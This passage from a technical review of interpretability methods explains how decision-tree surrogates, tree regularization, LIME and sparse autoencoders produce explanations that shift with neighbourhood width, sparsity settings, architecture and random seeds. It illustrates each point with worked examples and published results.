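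They then tried an output that is 1 only when ten inputs are all 1, and added two irrelevant inputs. Three greedy fits to the same data, differing only in random seed, computed exactly the same function, but their importance scores varied widely. Some of the ten necessary inputs scored close to zero, about the same as the irrelevant ones.

Two trees are predictively equivalent if they differ in layout but give the same output for every input. McTavish and colleagues detect this by converting each tree into a simplified logical formula, which is the same for equivalent trees. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a faster test that needs no simplification. The test pairs each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different answer, and checks whether any input could follow both. If none can, the trees are equivalent. The two perfect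 XOR trees pass this test.

Much of a Rashomon set can consist of such duplicates. For trees of depth up to 3 on the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues counted 12,785 near-optimal trees on average but only 2,135 distinct functions. On a coupon dataset, 666 trees represented only 55 functions. The duplicates also distort averages over the set, because a function counts once for each of its equivalent layouts. When they counted each function only once on COMPAS, age and juvenile crimes became more likely to have zero importance, and the number of prior offences became more likely to have high importance.

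Some of the differences between good trees are therefore only in layout, and they disappear when we compare the functions the trees compute. Layout still matters in practice if people follow the tree as a procedure. An office using the eight-leaf tree would collect c for every case and couldn't decide a case where c was missing, even though a and b are always enough.

Hall warns that there are few guarantees that a surrogate tree represents the model, and recommends always checking its error. That check would catch the depth-2 greedy tree, which is wrong on 40% of inputs, but not the eight-leaf tree, which is never wrong. A better check is to shuffle one input at a time and count how many answers change. Shuffling c changes no answers in either perfect tree, while shuffling a or b changes about half. This test works best on the network itself, because the two-leaf tree depends on c, and shuffling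 c there would only confirm the wrong explanation.

### Training the network to suit the tree

A small tree often can't imitate a complicated network well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, dealt with this by changing the network. Their method, tree regularization, trains the network to minimise

prediction error + λ · (average path length of a tree that imitates the network)

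The path length is the number of splits an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. During training, the procedure repeatedly fits a greedy tree to the network's current answers and measures its average path length. This average doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Wu, Hughes and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the average path length from the weights, and use the estimate as the penalty.

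One demonstration used points in a square, with a parabola separating the two classes. With a strong penalty, the network still predicted well, but its boundary became a few horizontal and vertical steps, the only kind an ordinary decision tree can produce. Strong versions of the standard penalties on weight size gave straight boundaries and poor predictions. On speech and medical tasks, the regularized networks were more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data.

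*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) explains that the tree's accuracy setting stays fixed during training, so the tree has to model the network well and only its size varies. We should therefore expect high fidelity from this method. That fidelity is good evidence about the network this training produces, and if a hospital uses that network, the tree fairly describes its answers. But it doesn't show what a network trained without the penalty would have done. In the parabola example, the data follow a curve, and the steps in the explanation come from the penalty.

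With tree regularization, the details of the tree builder influence the network as well as the explanation. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that training from different random starts often led to different solutions. One cause of unreliable training was that their tree software considered only a random sample of features at each split, so the same network could get a different path length each time. Fixing the seed cut the average squared error of the path-length estimates from 0.116 to 0.024. Because a single fixed seed might favour certain features, they also suggest averaging over several.

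Greedy splitting can have a similar influence. Suppose λ is 0.03 in the version of the XOR task where c agrees with the right answer 95% of the time. A network that computes a XOR b makes no errors, but a greedy tree fitted to it has c at the top and a path length of 3, for a total of 0.09. A network that outputs c has an error of 0.05 and a path length of 1, for a total of 0.08, so training favours it. With the best tree, the XOR network would have a path length of 2 and a total of 0.06, so training would favour that network instead. Greedy splitting therefore leads training to favour a network that relies on c, and a tree with c at the top describes that network correctly.

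## LIME: how neighbourhood width and feature limits set a local explanation

To explain why a network refused one particular loan, a surrogate has to match the network only on similar applications, so it can be narrower than a tree that covers every input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a popular way to fit such a surrogate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to explain the predictions of any classifier one at a time. The software or its user decides what counts as similar, and that decision strongly affects which explanation gets reported.

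### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME makes many altered copies of the input x that it is explaining. It deletes some words from a text, greys out patches of an image, or draws new values for the columns in a row of a table. It then runs the network on every copy and fits a linear model of a few features to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to x. It reports the largest coefficients as the explanation.

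In symbols, the surrogate g minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with at most K nonzero coefficients

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, f is the network, and the weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 3σ gets about 0.0001.

Finding the best K features exactly is usually too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso, the absolute-value penalty from the linear example. As the penalty weakens, features enter the surrogate one by one, and LIME keeps the first K and refits their coefficients without the penalty. Another option is forward selection, the greedy method from the same example.

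The version of LIME for tables has further settings, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail. By default, the software divides each column into four bins at the quartiles of the data. The surrogate depends only on whether each feature is in the same bin as in x, so an explanation reads, for example, "income between 30,000 and 45,000 raised the score".

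| Setting | What it controls | Usual choice for tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width | how quickly the weight falls with distance | a formula based on 0.75 |
| Samples | how many altered copies LIME makes | 5,000 |
| Discretization | whether the surrogate uses values or bins | four bins per feature |
| Feature limit K | how many features the explanation can contain | set by the user |
| Selection method | which K features it contains | lasso or forward selection |
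| Squared penalty | how strongly the fit pulls coefficients towards zero | strength 1 |

Published accounts differ on LIME's default width. With d features, it is √(0.75d) in Garreau and von Luxburg's paper on tabular LIME, 0.75d in their *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), 0.75√d in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), and 0.75 in *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022). For 16 features, these widths are about 3.5, 12, 3 and 0.75. The phrase "LIME with default settings" therefore doesn't make clear which neighbourhood an explanation describes.

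### One function with two opposite slopes

Suppose a network has one input and computes f(x) = x³ − x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. We turn the bins off, so the surrogate is a straight line in x. Suppose also that the copies, once weighted, follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation s. (With evenly spread copies, the kernel above gives s = σ/√2.) The best line passes through the origin by symmetry, and its slope is

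E[x·f(x)] / E[x²] = (E[x⁴] − E[x²]) / E[x²] = (3s⁴ − s²) / s² = 3s² − 1

The table also gives R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the line accounts for within the neighbourhood.

| Width s | Slope | Apparent effect of x | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.97 | lowers the output | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | lowers it slightly | 0.14 |
| 0.58 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | raises it | 0.40 |
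| 2 | +11 | raises it strongly | 0.56 |

The network, the input and the fitting method are the same in every row, so the width alone determines whether x seems to lower or raise the output. Each line is still the best straight-line fit at its own scale. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 lowers the output to about −0.1, and moving it to 2 raises the output to 6. Choosing a width therefore partly means choosing what size of change to explain. An applicant who might get a small pay rise needs a different slope from one who might double their income, and either could be misled by a slope reported without its width.

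The way LIME draws the copies can also limit the slope. If it draws them from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, the weights can only narrow that spread, so s can't exceed 0.5. The slope then stays between −1 and −0.25 at every kernel width. A user who tried many widths would conclude that the negative sign was robust, when in fact the sampling had ruled out a positive slope.

### What the coefficients converge to

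With the default bins, the width works differently. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for any bounded model, the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their analysis leaves out the squared penalty, which has little effect at ordinary widths. The formula for feature j can be rearranged as

coefficient j = average output with feature j in x's bin − average output with feature j in another bin

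Both averages use the weights exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features that have left x's bin and ν is the width.

The width therefore has no effect in the limit if the network adds up a separate function of each feature. The cubic is such a case, so with bins turned on, the position of the bin edges determines the sign instead. The width matters when features interact. Suppose moving the first feature into its bin raises the output by 0.5 if the second feature is in its bin, and lowers it by 0.5 otherwise. At ν = 0.5, the second feature is in its bin for 71% of the weighted copies, and the first feature's coefficient is +0.21. At ν = 1, the second feature is in its bin for only 35% of the weighted copies, and the coefficient is about −0.15.

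The bins also make explanations change abruptly. Two inputs that fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, while an input just across a bin edge can get a completely different one.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a variant that weights copies by their actual distance from x instead of by the number of changed bins. In this variant, the width affects the explanation even when the model is linear. They explained the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, which ignores the other eight features in the input. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x1, −4.1 for x2 and zero for the rest. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x2 was also zero, although the model relies on x2 as heavily as on x1. For a linear model, each coefficient is the true slope times the difference between the feature's average inside and outside the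 bin. Changing the width changes both averages, and for x2 they are equal at 0.53.

Both analyses show that, given enough samples, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to features that the model ignores. This is an advantage over the greedy tree, which put the useless input c at the top. It comes from drawing each feature independently, which would also separate the two identical columns in the linear example. But it also means LIME may query the network on combinations of feature values that never occur in real data.

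### When a narrow neighbourhood fails

A very small neighbourhood can fail to produce a useful explanation, even though almost any smooth function is close to a straight line at a small enough scale. Gaudel and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on a wine dataset with the bins turned off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the explained input itself. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

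The squared penalty adds to the problem in a narrow neighbourhood, where the weighted errors become so small that the penalty dominates the objective and pulls the coefficients towards zero (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020, *OptiLIME*). For the cubic, with 5,000 copies drawn with a standard deviation of 1 and a penalty of strength 1, the slope at s = 0.1 is about −0.81 instead of −0.97. At s = 0.01, it is −0.005, although the true slope there is almost exactly −1. At that width, the penalty makes LIME falsely report on every run that x has no effect.

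*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still used a narrow width of 0.1 and 200 samples per input "to preserve locality". Whether such a fit works depends on how far the copies spread. If ten features each vary with a standard deviation of 1, a typical copy has a squared distance of 10 from x. The kernel above then gives it a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the 200 copies contribute practically nothing to the fit.

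Less extreme changes in width also matter. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on German credit data and halved the width from the median distance between data points. One in five LIME coefficients changed sign. Some of these flips may be due to sampling noise, which can easily reverse a coefficient close to zero.

### The feature limit and the random seed

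The copies are random, so two runs with identical settings can give different explanations. In *S-LIME* (not the paper by Gaudel and colleagues), Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained the same breast cancer prediction 100 times. Each run used 1,000 copies and selected the top five features with the lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

The feature limit makes this noise more visible. If the fifth and sixth features have almost the same effect, a tiny change in the samples determines which one the reader sees, whereas a list of all the coefficients would show both with similar values. The limit is systematic, since every run reports exactly five features however many the network uses, but the choice between two nearly tied features is arbitrary.

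The instability was worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records. With 25 measurements per hour, LIME had 600 features to choose from. Zhou and colleagues compared the top-five lists from 20 runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share two features score 0.25. The average was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another.

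### Repairs for the noise

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, stabilized LIME, tests each step of the lasso. If the two leading candidates are so close that a new sample might reverse their order, it draws more copies and starts again. With up to 100,000 copies, the Jaccard index for the two patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78. The number of copies needs an upper limit because no amount of sampling can rank two features that matter equally.

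Another repair, DLIME, avoids random copies. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) says that DLIME groups the available data into clusters and uses these to define the neighbourhood, which makes the explanation deterministic. Visani and colleagues warn that this may approximate the network badly where there are few data points. Any error caused by the clustering also recurs each time the explanation is generated.

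More samples and deterministic neighbourhoods remove arbitrary selection but not systematic selection. In the cubic, more copies bring the slope closer to 3s² − 1 but do not change s. They also weaken the squared penalty, because its strength stays fixed while the summed error grows. *ABLE* (2025) calls an explanation stable if it survives minor noise in the input or a new sampling seed, and slopes of −0.97 and +2 can both pass that test.

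### Repairs for the width

Gaudel and colleagues' smoothed LIME draws perturbed copies of the input directly from the chosen neighbourhood and weights them equally. GLIME, another variant, also builds the kernel into the sampling. This gives the fit useful data even when the neighbourhood is narrow, and for a smooth network the coefficients then approach the true local slopes. For a small neural network on the COMPAS data, smoothed LIME raised the best average R² from 0.31 to 0.79. It doesn't help with very narrow neighbourhoods in decision trees, because their output is flat almost everywhere and the local slopes are zero.

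This repair removes a systematic error at small widths, but someone still has to choose the width. Gaudel and colleagues suggest the one with the highest R². For three inputs to the same deep network, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so a single default is unlikely to suit every input.

OptiLIME instead takes a target R² from the user and searches for the largest width that reaches it. Visani and colleagues found on a toy function that wider neighbourhoods gave more stable coefficients but a worse fit, so the largest acceptable width should also be the most stable. For the cubic, a target of 0.9 gives s = 0.31 and a slope of −0.71. But the fit improves again at larger widths, so a target of 0.5 matches both s = 0.43, where the slope is −0.45, and s = 1.35, where it is +4.45. OptiLIME's search begins with random widths, so the seed could determine the sign of the reported slope.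 Even when only one width matches, the target systematically selects for scales on which the network is nearly linear, whether or not the user asked about those scales.

The remaining option is to state the neighbourhood as part of the explanation. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, do this with a setting that fixes how likely each yes-or-no feature is to change. This setting is easier to interpret than a kernel width because it corresponds to the share of features that change, about a quarter at one value and one in seven at another. They also require the surrogate to match the network's output exactly at the explained input. LIME does not require this, and its surrogate failed to match that output in all 160 of their tests on neural networks.

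They judged explanations by relevance error, which for yes-or-no predictions is how often the network's answer changes among inputs to which the surrogate gives the same score as the explained one. LIME did worse than their exact method on 15 of 16 datasets and tied on the other. On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, LIME with 100,000 samples did worse than their methods with 100. More samples can therefore make LIME's explanation more repeatable without lowering its relevance error.

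However, LIME often had better fidelity, with an error of 0.094 against 0.104 on COMPAS. The exact-match requirement excludes some better-fitting surrogates, so it replaces one systematic choice with another that the user can see. It also doesn't determine the neighbourhood width, since every line in the table for the cubic matches the network exactly at x = 0. Reporting the slopes at both s = 0.1 and s = 1 would show users that small and large increases in x have opposite effects.

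## Sparse autoencoders: how the sparsity setting and architecture decide which features appear

Whereas LIME fits its surrogate to a network's outputs, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the activations at one layer inside the network as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents and interpret them as the concepts that the network represents.

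Whoever trains an SAE has to choose how many latents can be active on an input. A five-feature limit in LIME mostly just leaves out the sixth feature, but a limit that is too tight in an SAE also changes what the latents represent, because training fits the whole dictionary under that limit.

### Features instead of neurons

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A common explanation, superposition, assumes that the network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

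A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for many thousands at nearly right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, and each neuron then contributes to many features. If an SAE recovered the directions that represent features, researchers could see which features are active on an input and switch one off to test its effect.

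### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

For an activation vector x, the SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder turns those values, a, back into an approximation of x:

a = σ(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·a + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors (the biases), and σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the columns make up the dictionary. Training minimises

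‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(a)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. S is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Many SAEs add a term that revives dead latents, which are latents that never fire.

Without any pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could give each neuron two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would have zero reconstruction error, but we would learn nothing new from its latents. The main SAE variants avoid this in different ways.

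| Variant | What makes the activations sparse | What the researcher sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | σ replaces negative values with 0 (a ReLU), and S is the sum of the activations | λ |
| TopK | σ keeps the k largest values, with no penalty | k |
| BatchTopK | σ keeps the largest values across a whole batch, k per input on average | average k |
| JumpReLU | σ removes values below a learned threshold for each latent, and S roughly counts the active latents | λ |

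TopK and BatchTopK set L0, the number of active latents, directly. With the other two, researchers adjust λ until L0 reaches the value they want.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations it keeps. If a feature has strength m and its latent points in the right direction, the activation a that minimises (m − a)² + λ·a is m − λ/2 rather than m. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that activations lost up to about 25% of their magnitude at an L0 of about 22. TopK has no L1 penalty, so it avoids this shrinkage, but nearly 14% of its latents were dead.

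The same formula shows why L1 favours simple features. With λ = 0.5, a cue of strength 1 on a single latent keeps an activation of 0.75. A pattern with the same total strength (L2 norm) spread evenly over 25 latents has a strength of 0.2 on each, which is below λ/2 = 0.25, so all 25 activations become zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar argument to suggest that SAEs find words that often appear in reasoning, such as "wait", more easily than the reasoning itself. It offers the theory as motivation for its experiments, not as a proof about trained SAEs.

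### Two features and one active latent

Suppose a layer represents two features, f1 and f2, as perpendicular unit vectors. Each input contains f1 alone, f2 alone or both, with equal probability. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active on each input, and we give the active latent the best possible coefficient.

The error on an input is then its squared length times sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the latent. If the latents are f1 and f2, the error is zero when one feature fires alone. When both fire, the input has squared length 2 and lies 45° from each latent, so the error is 2 × ½ = 1. The mean squared error of the true dictionary is therefore 1/3.

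Rotating each latent 22.5° towards the other leaves every input 22.5° from its nearest latent, and sin²(22.5°) = (2 − √2)/4, or about 0.146. The error is 0.146 for each feature alone and 0.293 for the pair, so the mean is (2 − √2)/3, or about 0.195. Training would therefore favour these latents over the true ones, although neither matches a feature.

A lopsided dictionary has an even lower error. If one latent stays on f2 and the other turns 31.7° from f1 towards f2, the error is about 0.127, the lowest possible under this limit. The mirror image, with one latent exactly on f1, has the same error. Every best-fitting dictionary therefore contains a mixed latent, but which latent is mixed is arbitrary and could depend on the seed.

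The result changes if we relax the limit. The true features need 4/3 active latents on average, since one input in three contains both.

| Average L0 allowed | Dictionary | Mean squared error | Cosine between latents (absolute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true features | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | both rotated 22.5° inwards | 0.195 | 0.71 |
| 1 | one exact, one rotated 31.7° | 0.127 | 0.53 |
| 4/3 | true features | 0 | 0 |
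| 2 | true features | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | both rotated 10° outwards | 0 | 0.34 |

At an average of 4/3 active latents per input, the true dictionary is the only one with zero error, provided that activations can't be negative. Two of the three inputs can use only one latent each, so the latents must point exactly at those two inputs. The combined input can't be one of the two, because reconstructing the remaining feature would then require a negative activation.

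At an L0 limit of 2, many dictionaries have zero error, so the data no longer identify the true one. With a high limit, something other than error must determine which dictionary is chosen. A low limit is worse in one respect, because the true dictionary isn't among the good fits. At a limit of 1, it falls outside the Rashomon set for any tolerance below about 0.206.

### Training below the true L0

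Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with known features. In the smaller test, five features at right angles to each other each fired 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). The first feature tended to fire together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first.

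When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the first feature tend not to fire with the others, the four latents picked up a negative component of it instead. This could affect most latents in a language model, because many topics rarely occur together. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

The larger test had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. When it was 5, every latent was affected. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features held to the same L0.

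This is a problem for the standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. A method that found the true features would look worse on this plot wherever L0 was too low.

They also proved that the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Consider an input on which latent i is active, while feature j is present but its latent has missed the cut. Let their strengths be m_i and m_j. If we tilt latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε, the error from these two features changes from m_j² to

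(m_j − ε·m_i)² / (1 + ε²)

For small ε, the reduction is about 2ε·m_i·m_j. On inputs without this conflict, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε², which is much smaller. A slight tilt therefore always lowers the total error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct answer even if it starts there.

The proof assumes an SAE with no biases, whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. Under those assumptions, any two features that sometimes compete for a place mix with a positive sign, even if they are statistically independent. In the experiments, however, independent features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. This may be because the trained SAEs had biases, which can absorb a feature's average contribution. The evidence for negative mixing therefore comes only from the experiments.

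The L0 at the start of training can also affect which features an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50 features with a final L0 of 11, but started some at 20 and others at 2. Those that started at 20 learned the correct features. Those that started at 2 still had many wrong features at the end, even though 11 was the right setting, so checking only the final L0 would not reveal the problem.

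### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without knowing the true features. Latents point in more similar directions when many of them contain a bit of the same feature. The measure they chose is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latents. In the two-feature example, this average is zero for the true dictionary and positive for all the others in the table. With the 50 artificial features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

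They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. As a separate check, they used sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify texts by human-labelled properties. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the cosine measure began to rise steeply. Most public SAEs for which they found an L0 had one below 100.

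The measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single right L0, since at 750 some latents in another layer seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs handled a high L0 better, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

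Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable of six common benchmarks. It could separate very different SAEs, but when he compared four similar ones using 16 latents per probe, a different SAE scored highest in each of three training runs. The poor results at a very low L0 are therefore more convincing than any fine ranking of L0 values near 200. Even a perfect probing score would only show that latents match human labels, and the network might divide up its inputs differently.

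### Absorption and hedging

Mixing can also occur when one feature implies another. For example, whenever the word "short" appears, the feature "starts with S" should be present too. An SAE can represent the word with two latents, one for each feature, or with a single latent that points halfway between the two features' directions, while the "starts with S" latent stays off for this word.

If both features have strength 1, the two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while the combined latent has an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so an L1 penalty of any strength favours the combined latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect feature absorption.

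They found an example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, which made up for the difference. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. So the network was using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent a reader would check for it did not fire.

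Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common with a lower L0 and more latents. Their method counts only clear cases, so it probably underestimates how often absorption occurs. Because of absorption, someone who relied on a "deception" latent as an alarm could miss particular kinds of deception.

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but worsens what Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call feature hedging, in which a latent learns a mixture of features. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with only one latent on two features, where the second could fire only alongside the first. The latent learned about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, although its best use would seem to be to represent the first alone. *Sparse but Wrong* treats the mixing at low L0 as a version of feature hedging.

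Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error. The mixed latent gets each input partly right, which gives a lower squared error than getting one feature exactly right and missing the other. A stronger L1 penalty did not reduce hedging in this case, because adding some of the second feature doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. It did reduce hedging when the features were only weakly correlated and the second could also fire alone.

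To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of the missing features, those parts should move into the new latents. This happened most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still happened to some extent at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary, so the early latents can't leave gaps for later ones to fill. But each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, which increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight on the small groups so that the two errors partly cancelled. On Gemma-2-2b, this improved sparse probing and some other scores, though they don't expect one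 weighting to suit every feature.

The human label may also be part of the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the same first-letter task in 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Only 5% of the latents they matched to a letter fired on roughly the right set of words. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "b near the start" was a closer description. About half the words that activated an absorbing latent didn't start with the letter. They conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts rather than a specific concept absorbing a general one. This makes it harder to say what the correct latent would have been, but the "short" case still shows that reading one latent as "starts with S" leads to wrong predictions about when the network has that information.

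### What each encoder can separate

An SAE's architecture limits which features it can find, even at the same L0. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the nonlinearity σ in each common encoder is built from projections, which replace a vector with the nearest point in some set. For a ReLU, the set contains all vectors with no negative entries. For TopK, it contains only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. These sets determine the region of activation space in which a latent can fire.

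A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts form clusters at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, a latent can fire above 2.5 or below 1.5, but no single latent can pick out only the middle cluster. A TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its region can take more varied shapes, but every input activates the same number of latents. This suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, but a model may represent truth along one direction and the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions.

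Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), which compares x with a set of learned points, or prototypes, w_i:

a = projection of (−λ‖x − w_1‖², −λ‖x − w_2‖², …) onto the vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1

Here λ is a scaling factor inside the encoder. The projection sets the entries for distant prototypes to zero, and the number of nonzero entries depends on the input.

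| Encoder | A latent can isolate a concept if | Number of active latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, JumpReLU | a flat boundary separates it from the rest | varies with the input |
| TopK | it lies at a different angle from the rest | same limit for every input |
| SpaDE | it lies at a distance from the rest | varies with the input |

They tested these predictions on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did fairly poorly on both, while SpaDE reached 1 on both. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

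They also trained SAEs on two real networks. One was a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech. The other was DINOv2, an image model, which was given photographs from ten classes. In both cases, SpaDE's latents matched the labels best, and some matched a part of speech or an image class perfectly.

These results are good evidence that the encoder affects which concepts appear, but weaker evidence that SpaDE finds the features a network uses, because the researchers chose the categories, such as parts of speech and image classes. The concepts were also mutually exclusive, whereas a word can be a noun, refer to a country and start with C at the same time. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised, and they don't present it as the best SAE for every purpose.

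Zhang and colleagues found a related difference on 15 image and text categories. With ReLU SAEs, the best match for 13 of the categories was a combination of latents that all had to fire. When ReLU and TopK SAEs were considered together, the best match for 12 of the categories was a single TopK latent. A researcher who interprets latents one at a time could therefore find a concept with TopK and miss it with ReLU, even if the ReLU dictionary contains enough information to identify it.

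### Known features and real activations

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares architectures on a larger scale, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies. The SAEs trained on these activations have 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features.

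Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed the activations best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, despite reconstructing the activations badly. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.974, so the activations did contain the information. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations even better while its latents got worse.

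All the features in this benchmark are directions that add up, as SAEs assume, so a wrong assumption about how networks represent concepts can't explain the failures. The ranking of architectures may not carry over to language models, where nobody knows how many features there are or how strongly they correlate. Matryoshka SAEs do show the same pattern there, scoring well on benchmarks despite poor reconstruction, but those benchmarks measure feature quality only indirectly.

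*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that such scores are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the true features. On artificial data, three of four architectures explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On real language-model activations, SAEs with components frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour. A latent with a convincing description and a good benchmark score could therefore come from a largely random dictionary. Running the same tests on a frozen version would show how much of the result depends on what the SAE learned.

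## Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts

Two SAEs with the same architecture, sparsity setting and training data can learn different dictionaries because they start from different random weights. If a latent appears under one seed but not another, its place in the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. To measure how often this happens, researchers train the same SAE several times with different seeds and look for the latents of one run in the others.

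### Matching latents across runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run has no special connection to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore match latents by direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two latents point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so the usual cutoff of 0.7 is far above chance. It is also fairly loose, because it allows angles of up to about 45°.

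Best-match pairing matches each latent in the first dictionary to the most similar latent in the second, even if that latent has already been matched. One-to-one pairing uses every latent once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. The two methods usually give similar results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got almost the same set of matched latents.

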